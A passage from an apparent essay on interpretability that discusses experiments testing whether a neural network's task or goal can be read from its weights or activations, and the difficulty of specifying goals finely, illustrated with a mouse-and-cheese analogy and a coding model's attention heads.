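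Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be found inside a network, since different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways internally. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Identifying a task from raw weights is a hard version of the problem, because networks with very different weights can do the same thing. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead studied the activity of a single running model and checked their findings by changing that activity.

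Their question about how finely to specify a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or simply something yellow, and it may never meet a situation in which these goals would lead it to act differently. Reading its internal state might not reveal which goal it has, because what it is looking for may depend partly on what the yellow things around it usually are. Likewise, the attention heads in the coding model show that the model is about to check for palindromes, but not whether it would still do so if the user no longer needed the answer.
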